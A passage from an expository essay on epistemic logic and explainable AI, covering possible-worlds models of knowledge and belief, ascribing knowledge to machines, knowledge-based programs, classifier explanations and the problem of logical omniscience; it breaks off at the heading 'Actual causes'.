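# Epistemic logic and explainable AI: what formal accounts of knowledge and belief can and cannot explain

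## How epistemic logic describes knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. Logicians write "the agent knows that p" as the formula K p, and study when such formulas are true and which follow from others. An agent is anything we attribute knowledge or belief to, whether a person, a program or a robot. Researchers in explainable AI try to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Epistemic logic is relevant to their work because a successful explanation changes what somebody knows.

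The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces a general system of rules for reasoning about knowledge to the English philosopher Ralph Strode in 1387. The modern subject grew out of G. H. von Wright's work of 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka interpreted K in terms of possible worlds, as most logicians still do. Computer scientists adopted the idea because, as *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) points out, a program in a distributed system often has access to only a small part of the system and must act on what it can infer from that part.

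### Worlds an agent cannot tell apart

A possible world is one way things could be, complete with respect to the facts under discussion. A model of a lamp and a door, for example, can leave out the weather. According to Wang's *Beyond knowing that* (2016), Hintikka disliked the phrase "possible world" because his own models could contain partial descriptions of a world.

Suppose a robot stands in a room with a lamp and a door. Its camera shows whether the lamp is on, but it has no sensor that detects whether the door is locked. The statements *lit* ("the lamp is on") and *locked* ("the door is locked") can each be true or false, which gives four possible worlds.

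| World | Lamp | Door | Worlds the robot cannot tell apart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | on | locked | w1, w2 |
| w2 | on | unlocked | w1, w2 |
| w3 | off | locked | w3, w4 |
| w4 | off | unlocked | w3, w4 |

The camera gives the same picture in w1 as in w2, so these two worlds are indistinguishable for the robot, and so are w3 and w4. The definition of knowledge then reads:

K p is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world that the agent cannot tell apart from w.

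To find out what the robot knows at w1, one checks w1 and w2 and ignores the rest. (The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then".)

- K(*lit*) is true, because the lamp is on in both worlds.
- K(*locked*) is false, because the door is unlocked in w2. K(¬*locked*) is false too, because the door is locked in w1. The robot therefore does not know whether the door is locked.
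- K(*locked* ∨ ¬*locked*) is true all the same. The robot knows that the door is either locked or not, without knowing either half.
- K K(*lit*) and K ¬K(*locked*) are both true. At w1 and at w2 alike the robot knows about the lamp and is ignorant about the lock, so it knows that it has this knowledge and this ignorance.

To describe several agents, epistemic logic gives each one its own relation between the same worlds. Suppose the robot's owner is in the corridor, where she can see the lock but not the lamp. She cannot tell w1 from w3, so at w1 she knows that the door is locked but not whether the lamp is on. She does know that the robot knows whether it is on, because w1 and w3 are the only worlds she considers possible, and the robot knows in w1 that the lamp is on and in w3 that it is off. One agent can therefore know that another knows the answer without knowing it herself, which is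 roughly the position of a person dealing with an AI system.

### Announcements remove worlds

The model so far describes knowledge at a single moment. To describe learning, logicians let a truthful public announcement delete every world in which the announced sentence is false. If a loudspeaker truthfully announces that the door is locked, this deletes w2 and w4, leaving w1 and w3. At w1, the robot now considers only w1 possible, so K(*locked*) becomes true there. In the usual notation, [*locked*!] K(*locked*) holds at w1, which reads "after the truthful announcement that the door is locked, the robot knows that it is locked".

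The owner also learns from the announcement that the robot now knows the door is locked. Before the announcement, she knew that it did not. She learns nothing about the room, because she already knew the door was locked and she still cannot tell w1 apart from w3.

Announcing a true sentence can make it false. "The door is locked and the robot does not know it" is true at w1 and w3 and false at w2 and w4, so announcing it removes w2 and w4, as before. The robot then knows that the door is locked, which makes the sentence false.

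Statements of ignorance also carry information. *Epistemic Logic*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic*, retells a well-known puzzle in which three children can see each other's faces but not their own. Each face is either muddy or clean, so there are eight possible worlds. Their mother announces that at least one face is muddy, which leaves seven. She then asks whether anyone knows the state of their own face. If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean faces and know. Nobody says yes, so the three worlds with one muddy face are ruled out. She asks again, and two children say that they know. This rules out the world with three muddy faces, where no child could yet tell. In each of the three remaining worlds, exactly two children are muddy.

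### The principles of knowledge and belief

Certain formulas come out true in every model of the robot's kind, whatever the facts. Four of them have had most of the discussion.

| Name | In symbols | In words | Standard for belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, truth | K p → p | If an agent knows p, then p is true. | No |
| K, closure | (K p ∧ K(p → q)) → K q | An agent who knows p, and knows that p implies q, knows q. | Yes |
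| 4, positive introspection | K p → K K p | An agent who knows p knows that it knows p. | Yes |
| 5, negative introspection | ¬K p → K ¬K p | An agent who does not know p knows that it does not. | Yes |

Closure holds in every possible-worlds model, so these models idealise the agent as logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The other three principles depend on the relation between worlds. By a standard theorem, T holds throughout exactly when every world is among its own alternatives, and 4 exactly when the relation is transitive (if v is an alternative to w and u to v, then u is an alternative to w). Principle 5 requires any two alternatives to the same world to be alternatives to each other. The robot's relation, "gives the same camera picture", meets all three conditions because it is an equivalence relation, which sorts the worlds into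 separate groups. By a further theorem, the logic of equivalence relations is the system S5, which has the table's four principles as axioms and is the usual choice in computer science.

These principles fit people less well. Someone with misleading evidence may believe that p is false when it is true. She does not know that p is false, because nobody can know a falsehood. Negative introspection (principle 5) implies that she knows she does not know it. But she probably thinks she does know it, and *Epistemic Logic* gives this as a direct argument against the principle. Hintikka had already rejected principle 5 in 1962, though he kept principle 4. Principle 4 also has opponents, including the philosopher Timothy Williamson. On one version of the objection, a person knows p when she is safe from error in all situations similar to her own. Similarity is not transitive, so p may hold in all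 those situations but fail in a situation similar to one of them. She then knows p without knowing that she knows it.

Belief has its own operator, B, which has the same truth condition as the knowledge operator but uses a different relation between worlds. B p is true at w when p is true at every world compatible with what the agent believes at w. Those worlds need not include the actual one. Suppose the robot relies on an old report in its memory that the door is unlocked. At w1, only w2 is then compatible with its beliefs, so B(¬*locked*) is true although the door is locked. The logic of belief therefore drops T, and Hintikka took this to be what separates belief from knowledge. Most logicians replace T with D, which requires only that beliefs be consistent, ¬B(p ∧ ¬p). The resulting system is KD45.

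If a model combines S5 knowledge with KD45 belief, and an agent believes whatever it knows, then an agent that believes it knows p really does know p. To see why, suppose the agent believes that it knows p but does not know p. By negative introspection it knows that it does not know p, so it also believes that it does not know p. It now believes both K p and ¬K p, which D forbids. If we add the plausible assumption that believing something means believing that one knows it, every belief becomes knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the first result to Voorbraak (1993) and the collapse of belief into knowledge to Kraus and Lehmann (1986). It also reports a proof by van der Hoek that giving up any one of the four assumptions avoids the collapse. Negative introspection looks like the one to give up when modelling a user who is confident and wrong about a machine, since such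 a user believes she knows something that she does not know.

### Knowing that there is a reason and knowing the reason

So far K has applied to plain facts. Formalizing explanations also requires a quantifier, ∃x ("there is an x such that"), and a formula's meaning depends greatly on whether ∃x comes before or after K.

Ben arrives late for a meeting. Anna is sure that one of two things held him up: his train broke down, or his bicycle had a puncture. She has two worlds to consider. In one the breakdown explains the lateness, in the other the puncture does. Write E(x, *late*) for "x explains why Ben is late". In each of her worlds something explains it, so

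K ∃x E(x, *late*)

is true: Anna knows that there is an explanation. But the breakdown explains nothing in the puncture world, nor the puncture in the breakdown world. No single x does the job in both, so

∃x K E(x, *late*)

is false: there is no particular explanation that Anna knows to be the explanation. If Ben now says that his train broke down, and Anna takes his word for it, the puncture world disappears and the second formula becomes true. Anna knows why he was late. The inference runs in one direction only. Whoever knows the reason knows that there is one, and the converse fails, as it did for Anna until Ben spoke.

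Hintikka drew this contrast in 1962 for "who", distinguishing K ∃x (b = x), which means little more than that b is someone, from ∃x K (b = x), which means knowing who b is. Philosophers call the reading *de dicto* when the quantifier is inside K and *de re* when it is outside. Oddly, Hintikka did not extend the contrast to why-questions, and treated "why p?" as a special case in which the questioner's starting point and goal are both just K p. In *A Logic of Knowing Why*, Xu, Wang and Studer (2016) instead hold that a person who asks why p already knows that p has an explanation and wants to know one. This seems right, since Hintikka's version leaves the questioner with nothing to learn. Their example is Fermat's last theorem, which many people know to be true without knowing why.

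A true answer does not always get a person from one formula to the other. "The first speaker" is a correct but useless answer to the question of who gave the first speech, so Hintikka required that the questioner also know who the person named in the answer is. If Ben had said "whatever held me up", Anna still would not have known what held him up, because the phrase refers to the breakdown in one of her worlds and the puncture in the other. Evidence also differs from explanation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the length of a flagpole's shadow can justify a belief about the pole's height but does not explain why the pole is that high.

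The order of the quantifier and the knowledge operator also matters for action. In a card puzzle that van Ditmarsch and colleagues discuss, Alice and Betty each hold three of seven cards, Eve holds the last, and each player sees only her own cards. Alice knows that some card is Eve's, and that naming it would tell Betty the whole deal. But there is no particular card that Alice knows to be Eve's, so she does not know which one to name.

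### Explainable AI and three kinds of explanation

The name "explainable AI" became common with a research programme of that title, which the US Department of Defense's research agency, DARPA, launched in 2016. The programme covered the design of interfaces and explainable models, as well as the psychology of explanation. Another motive for explainability is legal. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that US credit statutes require lenders to give reasons when they turn down a loan. The field's terminology is unsettled, and "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" often compete. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons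 for a system's behaviour. On this definition, a system may be explainable to one person but not to another.

Much of the formal work concerns classifiers, functions that assign one of finitely many outputs to each combination of input features. For example, a lender's program might approve applicants who have either a permanent job and an income of at least £45,000 or a guarantor. It would then refuse a loan to an applicant with a permanent job, an income of £30,000 and no guarantor. The rule has the same form as an example in Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, and the income figures come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

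- An abductive explanation is a smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the outcome whatever the other features are: an income of £30,000 and no guarantor, which lead to refusal with or without a permanent job.
- A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change could alter the outcome while the others stay as they are: the income alone, or the guarantor alone.
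- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to differ: "if your income had been £45,000, you would have got the loan".

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) uses "abductive" in an older sense, inference to the best explanation of a surprising observation. In the loan case, however, the features suffice for the result, and nobody infers a hypothesis.

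Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse. A contrastive explanation identifies the income as a feature that could make the difference, but doesn't specify which income would. An applicant who comes back with £31,000 is refused again. A counterfactual explanation specifies a change that works, but "works" can be defined in several ways. Wachter and colleagues hold all other variables constant. Ignatiev and colleagues also define a stricter kind of counterfactual explanation that lists which other features must stay the same. Under that definition, adding a guarantor secures approval regardless of job and income, but raising the income to £45,000 secures it only if the applicant keeps the permanent job.

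Counterfactuals also involve possible worlds, but not the ones that matter for K. K depends on the worlds the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. The applicant knows that her income is £30,000, so these include no world in which she earns £45,000. A counterfactual depends on the worlds most similar to the actual one in which its supposition is true, even if the applicant knows that none of them is actual. To express "she knows that she would have got the loan with a higher income", a logic therefore needs two relations between worlds, one for what she cannot tell apart and one for similarity.

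## Explaining a machine's decision by what the machine knew

People often explain what a machine did by what it knew or did not know. For example, they may say that a robot waited because it did not know whether the door was locked, without looking inside the robot. Several computer scientists have held that such explanations can be literally true, because an observer may ascribe knowledge to a machine from outside, whatever its internal workings. Their definitions let the observer check whether the machine has that knowledge, and work well for simple machines. However, the definitions give wrong explanations when a machine has the information it needs but has not had time to work out what follows from it.

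### Beliefs for thermostats

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine, predict its behaviour or repair it. He thought ascription was easiest for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

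McCarthy granted that anyone with a complete listing of a program can work out what it will do without mentioning beliefs, but he thought the listing was often of little practical help. We usually cannot observe a program's state at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings may run a billion times too slowly. Ascribing beliefs can also speed up repairs, because an engineer who diagnoses a fault as a false belief needs to read only enough of the program to find out how that belief arose.

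*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives an example from McCarthy's own house, where it was too hot upstairs. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. Both guesses about beliefs were wrong, but they were specific enough for an inspection to rule them out.

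McCarthy also set conditions for a good ascription. The machine's beliefs should change in a reasonable way as its state changes, be as consistent as possible, and include the "obvious" consequences of some of its other beliefs. If we also ascribe goals, the machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve them. If two ascriptions account for the same behaviour, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs, so we ascribe none to stones. By these standards, we can ascribe three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. We can also ascribe one goal to it, which is to keep the room about right, but no belief about whether the heat is on. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language.

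Applying these conditions takes judgement, so two observers could ascribe different beliefs to the same machine. McCarthy expected this to be rare. He compared it to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that the solution is unique but two solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. He had no proof that this holds for machines, which matters for explanation because two equally good ascriptions would give competing reasons for the same action.

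### Knowledge as a match between the machine and its surroundings

Other researchers replaced the judgement with a definition. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, described the then-current view that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence expressing that fact, or if it can derive such a sentence from others it has stored. He contrasted this with the situated-automata approach, which defines knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. A machine in a certain state knows that p if p is true whenever the machine is in that state. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, pointed out that knowledge in this sense can satisfy the principles of S5 even though the machine stores no formulas.

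*Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a page on situated automata from Oxford's computer science department, describes how they applied the idea to design. The designer specifies in a logic of knowledge what the agent should be like, then compiles the specification into a digital machine. The machine responds within provable time limits and contains no symbolic expressions, so it can know that a door is locked without storing the sentence "the door is locked".

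Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, gave this notion of knowledge a general model, which they later developed in a textbook with Yoram Moses. Researchers now call such a model an interpreted system. It has these parts:

- The local state of an agent is the information it has at a given moment, such as its sensor readings and the contents of its memory.
- A global state ⟨e, l₁, …, lₙ⟩ consists of the state e of the environment and the local states of the n agents.
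- A run is one complete way in which the system could develop over time. It assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A run r together with a time m is a point, written (r, m).
- A system is a set of runs. The interpretation specifies which basic facts are true at which points.

The definition of knowledge is then:

K p is true for an agent at a point if and only if p is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state.

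This is the definition from the robot and the lamp, with points as the possible worlds. The model adds a way to derive the relation between worlds from how the agent is built, since that determines which worlds it can tell apart. Two worlds are related when the agent has the same local state in both. This is an equivalence relation, so S5 holds.

Suppose a thermostat immediately switches the heat on when the temperature falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21, and otherwise leaves the switch alone. Its local state is just the position of the switch. When the switch is on, the temperature may be anything below 21, so the thermostat knows that the temperature is below 21 but not whether it is below 19.5. If we also count the position of its temperature sensor as part of its local state, it knows much more, including whether the room is too cold, too hot or about right. So what we can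 say a machine knows depends on what we count as part of its state.

It also depends on which runs the observer includes. If the observer adds runs in which the sensor sticks and the heat stays on in a room at 30 degrees, the position of the switch no longer guarantees anything about the temperature. The thermostat then no longer knows that the room is below 21 degrees, even in runs where the sensor works. McCarthy's thermostats could be mistaken, but nothing can know a falsehood, so an explanation of a mistaken action has to use belief. A simple way to define belief here is to consider only the runs without faults. A thermostat with a stuck sensor then falsely believes that the room is below 21 degrees, which is why it leaves the heat on.

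Consistency with S5 does not guarantee that a machine can reach a given state of knowledge. Fagin and colleagues imagine two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe an unchanging environment and then exchange honest messages, never forgetting anything. Suppose Alice does not know whether it is raining in San Francisco, but knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it is, or it is not raining and Bob does not know that it isn't. No axiom of S5 forbids this. But if it were not raining, neither robot would know that, yet Bob could tell Alice "I don't know that it is raining", and she would work out that it is not. Two robots cannot discover a fact about the weather just by talking if neither had any information about it, so it must be raining. Since this argument holds in every situation where Alice has the same information, she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the initial description.

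The argument fails if p is "the line between us is working". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob now knows p, but Alice does not know whether he got the message. If the line were down, Bob couldn't tell a lost message from one that Alice never sent. Alice is therefore in the state of knowledge that was impossible when p was about the weather. An observer who explains an action by a complicated state of knowledge has to check both that the description is consistent and that the particular system can reach that state.

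Limited memory also restricts what can be explained later. An agent that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, so Fagin and colleagues treat a machine with finitely many states as the standard example of an agent that forgets. If a machine overwrites the reading it acted on, its later local state may no longer contain the knowledge that explained the action. An investigator would then need a record of the machine's state when it acted.

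### Programs that test for knowledge

To explain a machine's action, we have to connect what the machine knows to what it does. A knowledge-based program does this by testing what the machine knows where an ordinary program would test variables. For the robot at the door, the program might say to go through if K(*unlocked*), call the owner if K(*locked*), and otherwise try the handle. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) traces such programs to a 1997 article by Fagin and others.

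A computer cannot run this directly, because "K(*unlocked*)" is not a variable in the robot's memory. The designer has to find an ordinary program that does the same thing by acting on local states. Suppose the robot stores the result of trying the handle, the handle gives way only if the door is unlocked, and nobody touches the lock in the meantime.

| What is in the robot's memory | What the robot knows about the door | Action |
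|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | neither that it is locked nor that it is unlocked | try the handle |
| "gave way" | that it is unlocked | go through |
| "resisted" | that it is locked | call the owner |

The first and last columns are the ordinary program, and the middle column gives the reasons. The robot went through because it knew that the door was unlocked. This explanation is true because the knowledge-based program contains the rule and the door is unlocked at every point where the memory reads "gave way", and both facts can be checked. The rules also give a counterfactual: without this knowledge, the robot would have tried the handle or called the owner.

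Explaining a decision by what the machine knew is most helpful when the machine fails to act. If a robot stands in front of an unlocked door and tries the handle, it hasn't gone through because it doesn't know the door is unlocked. The state of the door doesn't explain this. The same explanation applies to a robot with different hardware, such as one that gets a radio signal from the lock. McCarthy noticed this advantage for thermostats, which vary more in how they measure temperature than in the beliefs we would ascribe to them.

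However, the explanation does not single out one fact as the reason. Suppose a green light is on in exactly those runs in which the door is unlocked. Then the robot knows the light is on exactly when it knows the door is unlocked, and a program that tests K(*green*) produces the same behaviour as one that tests K(*unlocked*). This system therefore cannot show whether the robot went through because it knew about the door or because it knew about the light. To find out, an observer must consider a larger system that includes runs in which the light fails, and check which rule still fits the robot's behaviour.

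Explaining a decision by what the machine knew can also be circular, because what an agent knows depends on the set of runs, which depends on what the program does. Suppose a robot has one chance to switch on a lamp that nobody else can reach, and its rule is "if you know that the lamp will never be on, switch it on". If the robot does nothing, the lamp stays off in every run, so the robot knows that the lamp will never be on and should have switched it on. If it switches the lamp on, it lacks that knowledge and should have done nothing. So no ordinary program carries out this rule. The rule "if you know that the lamp will be on, switch it on" has two implementations, one that always switches the lamp on and one that never does. In the first, the robot knows that the lamp will be on only because its program switches it on, so this knowledge doesn't explain the decision.

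Both rules are about the future. If the tests concern only the present, and the agent's state includes the time, then exactly one implementation is guaranteed to exist. Finding an implementation can still take a great deal of computation. Huang and van der Meyden give this as the motive for their variant of knowledge-based programs, for which they reduce the search to a sequence of model-checking problems. (Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formal model of a system satisfies a formula.)

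### A classifier that cannot see every feature

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, apply the same notion of knowledge to a classifier. They treat the classifier as an agent that may be unable to see all the features of the case it has to decide. An epistemic classifier model is a triple (S, f, Obs):

- S is a set of possible inputs, or instances. Each feature is either true or false of an instance.
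- f is the function that assigns a decision to each instance in S.
- Obs is the set of features that the classifier can see.

Two instances are indistinguishable if they agree on every feature in Obs. The instances in S are the worlds, and K then has its usual truth condition. The visible features serve as the local state.

In their example, a lender's program considers four features: whether the applicant is male, is employed, owns a property and lives in the city centre. It accepts an applicant who is employed and is also either male or an owner. A woman who owns an apartment and lives in the centre applies online. She is employed but forgets to give her employment status on the form. The program cannot distinguish her from an otherwise identical applicant without a job, whom it would reject. If *accept* and *reject* stand for the two decisions, the following formulas are true.

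- ¬K(*accept*) ∧ ¬K(*reject*). The system does not know what to decide.
- K(*employed* → *accept*). The system knows that if she is employed, she is accepted. Only one of the two instances has her employed, and in that one f accepts her.
- K(*employed* → AXp(*employed* ∧ *owner*, *accept*)). Here AXp(x, d) means that x is an abductive explanation of decision d. The system knows that if she is employed, then her job and her property explain the acceptance.

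The instance in which she is employed shows why the third formula holds. Anyone with a job and a property gets the loan, whatever their sex and address, so these two features guarantee the outcome. Neither is enough alone, because a woman with a job and no property is rejected, and so is an owner without a job. The pair is therefore a smallest sufficient set, as the definition of an abductive explanation requires. If she has no job, that alone explains her rejection, and the system knows this too. It therefore knows the explanation for each case before it knows which decision to make.

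We can turn this into a knowledge-based program: if K(*accept*), lend; if K(*reject*), refuse; otherwise, ask for the missing information. The program asks the applicant about her job because it doesn't know which decision is right, and it doesn't need to ask about anything else.

Suppose instead that the woman rents her apartment and again leaves out her employment. The missing feature now makes no difference to the decision.

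| Applicant | If employed | If not employed | What the system knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman, owner | accept | reject | neither decision |
| woman, tenant | reject | reject | that it rejects her |

The system now knows that the decision is to reject. It also knows an explanation: being a woman without a property guarantees rejection with or without a job, and neither feature alone does so. If she has no job, that is a second explanation of her rejection, but the system doesn't know it.

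Whenever a classifier has finitely many features, a system that knows its decision also knows a particular abductive explanation for it. This follows from the definitions. If the system knows its decision, the visible features together guarantee it, and so does some smallest subset of them. Since the system sees every feature in that subset, it knows that the subset is an abductive explanation. So ∃x K holds as well as K ∃x. The proof requires the classifier f to be the same in every instance the system considers, so it does not cover an agent that is uncertain about the classifier.

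The system can still be ignorant of other things about its own decision. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex, would have changed it. If the tenant is employed, her rejection is biased, because the program would have accepted a man with the same job and apartment. If she has no job, it is not biased, because the program rejects everyone without a job. The system therefore knows that it rejects her, and knows an explanation that mentions her sex, without knowing whether the rejection is biased. To find out, it would have to learn whether she has a job, even though she is rejected either way.

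These results are definitions and short proofs about a rule with four features. They show that the concepts fit together, but not whether an applicant would find such explanations helpful.

### Logical omniscience

All these ascriptions idealise the machine as logically omniscient. This follows from the closure principle and the rule of necessitation. Under the latter rule, if a formula is a theorem, then so is the statement that the agent knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes necessitation in its definition of a normal modal logic.

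1. Suppose that q follows logically from p. Then p → q is a theorem.
2. By necessitation, K(p → q) is a theorem as well.
3. By closure, if K p and K(p → q) are true, then K q is true.
4. Since K(p → q) is always true, K p → K q is a theorem.

If q follows from several known facts together, one applies closure once for each fact. Necessitation alone makes the agent know every theorem of the logic, however long its shortest proof. Reichgelt (1989) derives both conclusions from possible worlds in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*. A sentence that is true in every world is true in every world the agent considers possible, and wherever the agent's beliefs are all true, their consequences are true too. He objects that people have limited resources and cannot infer everything that follows from their beliefs.

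Machines have limited resources too, and the idealisation produces false explanations of their decisions. Suppose a delivery company's program stores thirty orders, a deadline for each, and the driving times between the addresses. The designer wants it to follow the rule "if K(*no route meets every deadline*), phone a customer". Today no route meets every deadline. This follows from the stored figures, so it is true at every point where the program has those figures in memory, and by definition the program knows it. But the program searches for only ten seconds, checks some of the routes, and phones nobody.

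To an observer who relies on the ascription, the program seems to have disregarded its own rule or to have had some other goal. According to the ascription, it knew that no route would work, and its rule was to phone in that case. In fact, it did not phone because it had not finished searching. Strictly speaking, the program does not implement the rule, and no program could unless it can settle the question in the time available. But an observer who does not know about the time limit cannot work this out from the ascribed knowledge.

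The same thing happens with classifiers. In Liu and Lorini's model, the function f is the same in all instances, so a system that sees every feature knows every abductive explanation of each of its decisions. Many real programs compute decisions without computing explanations. If such a program sends a rejected applicant no reasons, the model implies that it knew the reasons and did not give them. McCarthy wondered when we could legitimately say that a machine knows someone wants a reservation to Boston, and could provide one, but won't. If we modeled machines as logically omniscient, we would say such things far too often.

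Fagin and colleagues do not claim that a machine can use all the knowledge they ascribe to it. They call this knowledge "external", meaning that a designer can use it to reason about the system but a process cannot answer questions based on it. This is a good defence of their definition, but it limits the explanations the definition supports. The explanation "it did a because it knew p" is safe when the designer has worked out in advance which local states guarantee p, as with the robot at the door, which only has to look up one item in its memory. It is also safe for situated automata, because the compiler does the reasoning before the machine starts. It is not safe when the machine has to reach p by its own computation. McCarthy's looser conditions avoid this problem by requiring only the obvious consequences, but he does not define "obvious".

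### What it costs to drop omniscience

One repair, the logic of awareness that Fagin and Halpern proposed in 1987, keeps the possible worlds and also specifies which formulas an agent is aware of. According to *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* (Lorini and Romero, 2019), an agent in this logic explicitly believes a formula if it implicitly believes the formula and is aware of it. Implicit belief is belief in the old sense, which means that the formula is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible. An agent can then explicitly believe p and p → q without explicitly believing q, because it may be unaware of q.

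The drawback is that somebody has to supply the list of formulas. For the delivery program, we would have to leave "no route meets every deadline" off the list only because the program has not worked it out. In the ordinary sense, the program is aware of the question, since it is searching for an answer. The explanation "It did not phone because it was not aware that there was no route" therefore only repeats that the program had not worked this out. The filter can also only remove beliefs. If a bug leads the program to conclude that there is no route when there is one, awareness logic cannot describe the resulting belief, because it was never among the implicit ones.

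Halpern, Moses and Vardi's account of algorithmic knowledge models an agent's computation by including an algorithm, as well as data, in the agent's local state. Given p and the data, the algorithm returns "yes", "no" or "don't know", and the agent knows p algorithmically if it returns "yes". After ten seconds the delivery program's algorithm returns "don't know", so the program does not know algorithmically that there is no route, which is why it phones nobody. This explanation implies that the program would have phoned if it had been given a longer time limit, which an engineer can test.

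Most of the logic no longer holds under this repair. Closure fails, because an algorithm may answer "yes" to p and to p → q but "don't know" to q. Even the principle that knowledge is true fails, unless somebody has shown that the algorithm answers "yes" only to truths. The observer must also have the algorithm, even though the method's main attraction was that it didn't require looking inside the machine.

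Lorini and Romero use belief bases. A belief base is a list of the sentences that an agent actively holds true, and it need not be closed under deduction. Their logic has two operators:

- △p, "the agent explicitly believes p", is true if and only if p is in the agent's belief base.
- □p, "the agent implicitly believes p", is true if and only if p is true in every alternative that satisfies all the sentences in the base. The alternatives come from a shared stock of situations compatible with what the agents commonly take for granted.

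If an agent's base contains only p and p → q, then △p and △(p → q) are true, but △q is false because q is not in the base. □q is still true, because q holds in every alternative that satisfies the base. The principle △p → □p therefore holds, but its converse fails. Standard models start from a relation between worlds, while here the relation is computed from the base.

The two operators help with explanation by separating two kinds of ignorance. If the delivery program does not implicitly believe that no route exists, it lacks some data, such as a driving time. If it believes this implicitly but not explicitly, it has the data but has not drawn the conclusion. To get the program to phone next time, someone would need to supply the missing data in the first case and allow more computing time in the second.

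Belief bases also limit the damage from contradictions. Reichgelt points out that in a standard model, an agent with inconsistent beliefs believes everything. Suppose a lender's system merges two databases, one listing an applicant as employed and the other as unemployed. The system then implicitly believes every sentence, including that she should be accepted and that she should be rejected. But it explicitly believes only the entries in its belief base, so an observer can trace an odd decision to the two that conflict.

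Lorini and Romero apply the distinction to robots that reason about people. They say existing robots can represent a person's beliefs about another's beliefs, but nothing deeper. Standard epistemic logic allows any depth, but it represents only what the person could work out with enough time, so a robot that relies on it will overestimate what its user has worked out. If she has heard that the door locks at six and that it is past six, the robot will assume she believes the door is locked, and may not tell her. With belief bases, the robot can represent that she believes both premises but hasn't drawn the conclusion.

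Lorini and Romero prove that, with this repair, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable takes an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length, even when agents act and some of them observe the actions. The drawback is how finely the lists distinguish sentences. An agent whose base contains p ∧ q does not explicitly believe p unless p has its own entry, although a person who believes both surely believes each. The base also cannot contain sentences about implicit belief, so an agent cannot explicitly believe that somebody else could infer something.

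| Account | The agent believes or knows q if | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | q is true in every world it considers possible | ascribes all the logical consequences |
| Awareness | q passes the same test and is on the list of formulas it is aware of | someone must supply the list; errors in reasoning are left out |
| Algorithmic knowledge | its algorithm answers "yes" to q | requires the algorithm; few logical principles survive |
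| Belief bases (explicit belief) | q is in its store of sentences | requires a store of sentences; even trivial consequences can be missing |

For a program that stores sentences, belief bases give the best explanations of the four, because each explicit belief corresponds to an entry that an engineer can find and correct. Algorithmic knowledge is better suited to a program that searches, where the time limit matters more than the stored data. Both require someone to examine how the machine represents or computes what it knows, a requirement that Rosenschein had removed. A situated automaton contains no sentences to list. Nobody can simply read such a list off a trained neural network either, which is one reason some researchers try to measure a network's beliefs instead of ascribing them.

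## Why an explanation depends on what its recipient already knows

Whether a statement explains something depends partly on what the recipient already knows. In an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, someone asks why a Mr Johansson has lung cancer and is told that he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. She will accept this as an explanation unless she already knew it, in which case she may still need to learn that asbestos causes cancer. In *Causes and Explanations*, which first appeared in 2005, Halpern and Pearl (2014) agree with Gärdenfors that something is an explanation only relative to an epistemic state, which is the set of situations the recipient considers possible, sometimes with probabilities.

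### From surprise to causes

Gärdenfors's own definition, in *Knowledge in Flux* (1988), relies on surprise. As Halpern and Pearl restate it, φ is the fact that puzzles the recipient, e is the proposed explanation, and Pr gives her present probabilities. Pr⁻ gives the probabilities she would have if she were not yet certain of φ and as little else as possible were different. Then e explains φ to her under three conditions:

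- Pr(φ) = 1. She is certain of φ.
- 0 < Pr(e) < 1. She is not certain whether e is true.
- Pr⁻(φ | e) > Pr⁻(φ). Learning e would have led her to expect φ more strongly.

These conditions are too weak. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, but on 80% of the days when the barometer falls. For someone who sees the rain but hasn't looked at the barometer, a fall in the barometer then meets the conditions for explaining the rain. Halpern and Pearl object that this confuses correlation with causation, since pushing the needle back up would not stop the rain. They replace the third condition with a causal one.

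### Actual causes

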